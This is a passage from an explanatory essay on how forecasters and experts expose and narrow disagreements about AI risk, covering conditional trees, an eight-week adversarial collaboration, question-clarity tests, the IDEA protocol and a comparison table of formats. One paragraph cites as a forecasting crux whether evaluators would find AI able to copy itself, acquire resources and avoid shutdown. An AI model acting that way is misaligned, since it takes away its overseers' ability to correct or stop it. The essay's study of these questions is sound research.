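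Such small averages can easily mislead. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.94%, almost four times as high as before, but five of the seven people who answered had not changed their forecasts. Most of the increase came from one person who raised their forecast from 1% to 4.2%.

All these scores also depend on people's guesses about how they will change their minds. A sceptic may say that a million deaths would raise their estimate twentyfold, then find reasons to dismiss the disaster if it happens. Nobody can check these guesses until the first questions resolve in 2030.

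Dai and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring actual changes in betting odds. They had eight language models propose cruxes for 293 questions on the betting site Polymarket, and measured how far the odds moved around the time each crux was settled. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked the time at random. Scores rose strongly with a model's general ability, so later models may do better. For now, the results only weakly support the hope that models could replace the interviews, the most laborious part of building the trees.

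Language models are also poor at predicting what their own forecasts will disagree about. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast basketball games and news events many times, and compared pairs of forecasts to find factual questions they disagreed on. When the models were asked to list these questions in advance, their lists overlapped with the actual ones less than they would have if the two had been shuffled at random. For example, a model predicted that a basketball forecast would depend on free throws, but the forecasts differed over how often one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball.

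People may be better at this than models are. But the result suggests that having everyone write down their forecast with reasons, and then comparing the reasons in pairs, is an easy precaution. A group that only asks its members what they think they disagree about may spend a meeting on the wrong question.

### Eight weeks between sceptics and the concerned

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on research that could show who is right. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes Rosenberg's eight-week study, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated eleven concerned experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

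The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate may not have caused even these small changes, since many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard.

The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides hadn't listened to or understood each other. This seems unlikely, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

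Another possible explanation was that they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, the next few years might settle the matter. One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected it to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger said that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

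A question can be important to both sides without bringing them together. Suppose Karin puts the risk at 40% and Luis at 20%. If an alarming test result would raise both estimates by ten points and a reassuring one would lower both by ten, they would each learn a lot from the result and still be 20 points apart. The institute therefore uses a separate score, the value of discrimination, which measures how much a question is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. It suggests that very high scores are unlikely, because two people who knew of a question that would probably settle their dispute would already disagree less.

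The organisers found more support for the remaining explanations, that the groups had different expectations about the distant future and different views of how the world works. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments, which the concerned group gave more weight.

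The two groups seemed to agree that "powerful AI", which the organisers defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Karger warned that the groups may still have had different levels of ability in mind. Their dates for AI taking over as the main force were 405 years apart, which is a reason to suspect this, although some sceptics explained the gap by saying that AI would also need strong physical abilities. The organisers could have followed up by asking each person what such an AI would be able to do in its first year.

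They also came close on a question about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This suggests that the sceptics mostly expect AI to be dangerous later, rather than safe. But the organisers had both extended the date and added milder disasters, so one group might have been thinking mainly of extinction and the other mainly of widespread misery. Asking about extinction alone over a thousand years would show how much of the agreement comes from the longer period.

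The study was small, and nearly all the sceptics were generalist forecasters, while the concerned participants were specialists suggested by the study's funder or by people in the effective altruism movement. Differences in training or social circle could therefore explain some of the apparent disagreement about AI. Participants seem to have felt their peers' influence, because one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds.

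*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with much less work. It used an algorithm to map the arguments that supporters and critics of AI had made on a popular podcast, and found that they differed mainly over causes and predictions and much less over moral values. This method can include people who would never join an eight-week study, but it doesn't let researchers ask speakers what they meant by "unlikely".

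People are stubborn in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Many said they had gained a more detailed understanding of the problem. That was also the main benefit of the AI study, which showed that the two sides disagreed more about when AI could become dangerous than about whether it ever could.

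### Agreeing on the question before the estimates

A long debate is wasteful if the participants are forecasting different events. Decision analysts guard against this with the clarity test. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will there be major progress in AI safety by 2030?" fails because that person would still have to ask what counts as "major".

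McCaslin and colleagues put their interviewees' suggestions through a similar process. A writer drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases where the rules would give the wrong answer. Colleagues criticised the drafts, and the interviewee could comment on the result. The suggestion that AI might take away people's power became a list of thresholds, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

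Precise rules can fail to capture the original worry. Someone who fears losing power to machines may be just as worried if 4% of citizens can't vote, even if the rule sets a higher threshold. Longer rules are also harder to read, and people may answer a simpler question instead, as some probably did when LEAP asked about the panel's view of "rapid" progress. It helps to have participants restate the question in their own words before they forecast.

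The IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") protocol builds such checks into a group procedure. Researchers have used it mostly in ecology and biosecurity. Each expert studies the question and privately writes down a first estimate. The experts then see all the estimates without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and any differences in how they understood the question. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically, so the experts never have to agree on a figure. The older Delphi method also uses anonymous rounds of estimates with feedback, but traditionally without an open discussion.

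In the first round, the members of Kent's Board would have given estimates from 20% to 80%. Discussion might then have revealed that one member was thinking of a full invasion and another of border raids. If their second estimates were much closer together, different readings of the question probably explained some of the gap, though persuasion or deference to a senior colleague could also have narrowed it. The remaining spread would have been the Board's real disagreement, which it could have reported to the President in the estimate.

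### Choosing a format

A group can start with the formats that take little effort and move to the more demanding ones only if its members' estimates are far apart. Lohn's two questions about the evidence for and against a risk are among the easier formats. The table lists the formats roughly from least to most effort.

| Format | What it exposes | What it misses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
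| Probability word alone | Large differences in likelihood | Differences among people who choose the same word | Seconds | Many studies show that readers differ widely |
| Word and number | How much a shared word hides | Reasons, and different readings of the event | About a minute | The arithmetic is exact, but the numbers can depend on the format |
| Percentage and "1 in X" | Estimates that change with the format | Reasons | A few minutes | One striking experiment with the public, which also changed the examples |
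| Several points on a distribution | Each person's uncertainty, and differences behind equal medians | Reasons | A few minutes per question | Large surveys, whose dates shift with the question format |
| Prediction of other people's answers | Mistaken beliefs that others agree | Who is right | A few minutes per question | One tournament found such mistakes about AI risk |
| Evidence for and against, asked separately | Whether people differ over the danger or over reasons to feel safe | Which facts would change their minds | Two extra questions | A proposal with worked examples |
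| IDEA protocol | Different readings of the question | Worries that the agreed wording leaves out | Hours, with a facilitator | Used in other fields, with little evidence on AI risk |
| Conditional trees | Events that people expect would change their minds | Beliefs that no near-term event would test | 24 interviews and 75 written questions in the AI study | One small study |
| Adversarial collaboration | Differences in timing, reasoning and worldview | Views of people who won't take part | Eight weeks, with medians of 31 and 80 hours per person | One study of 22 people on AI risk |
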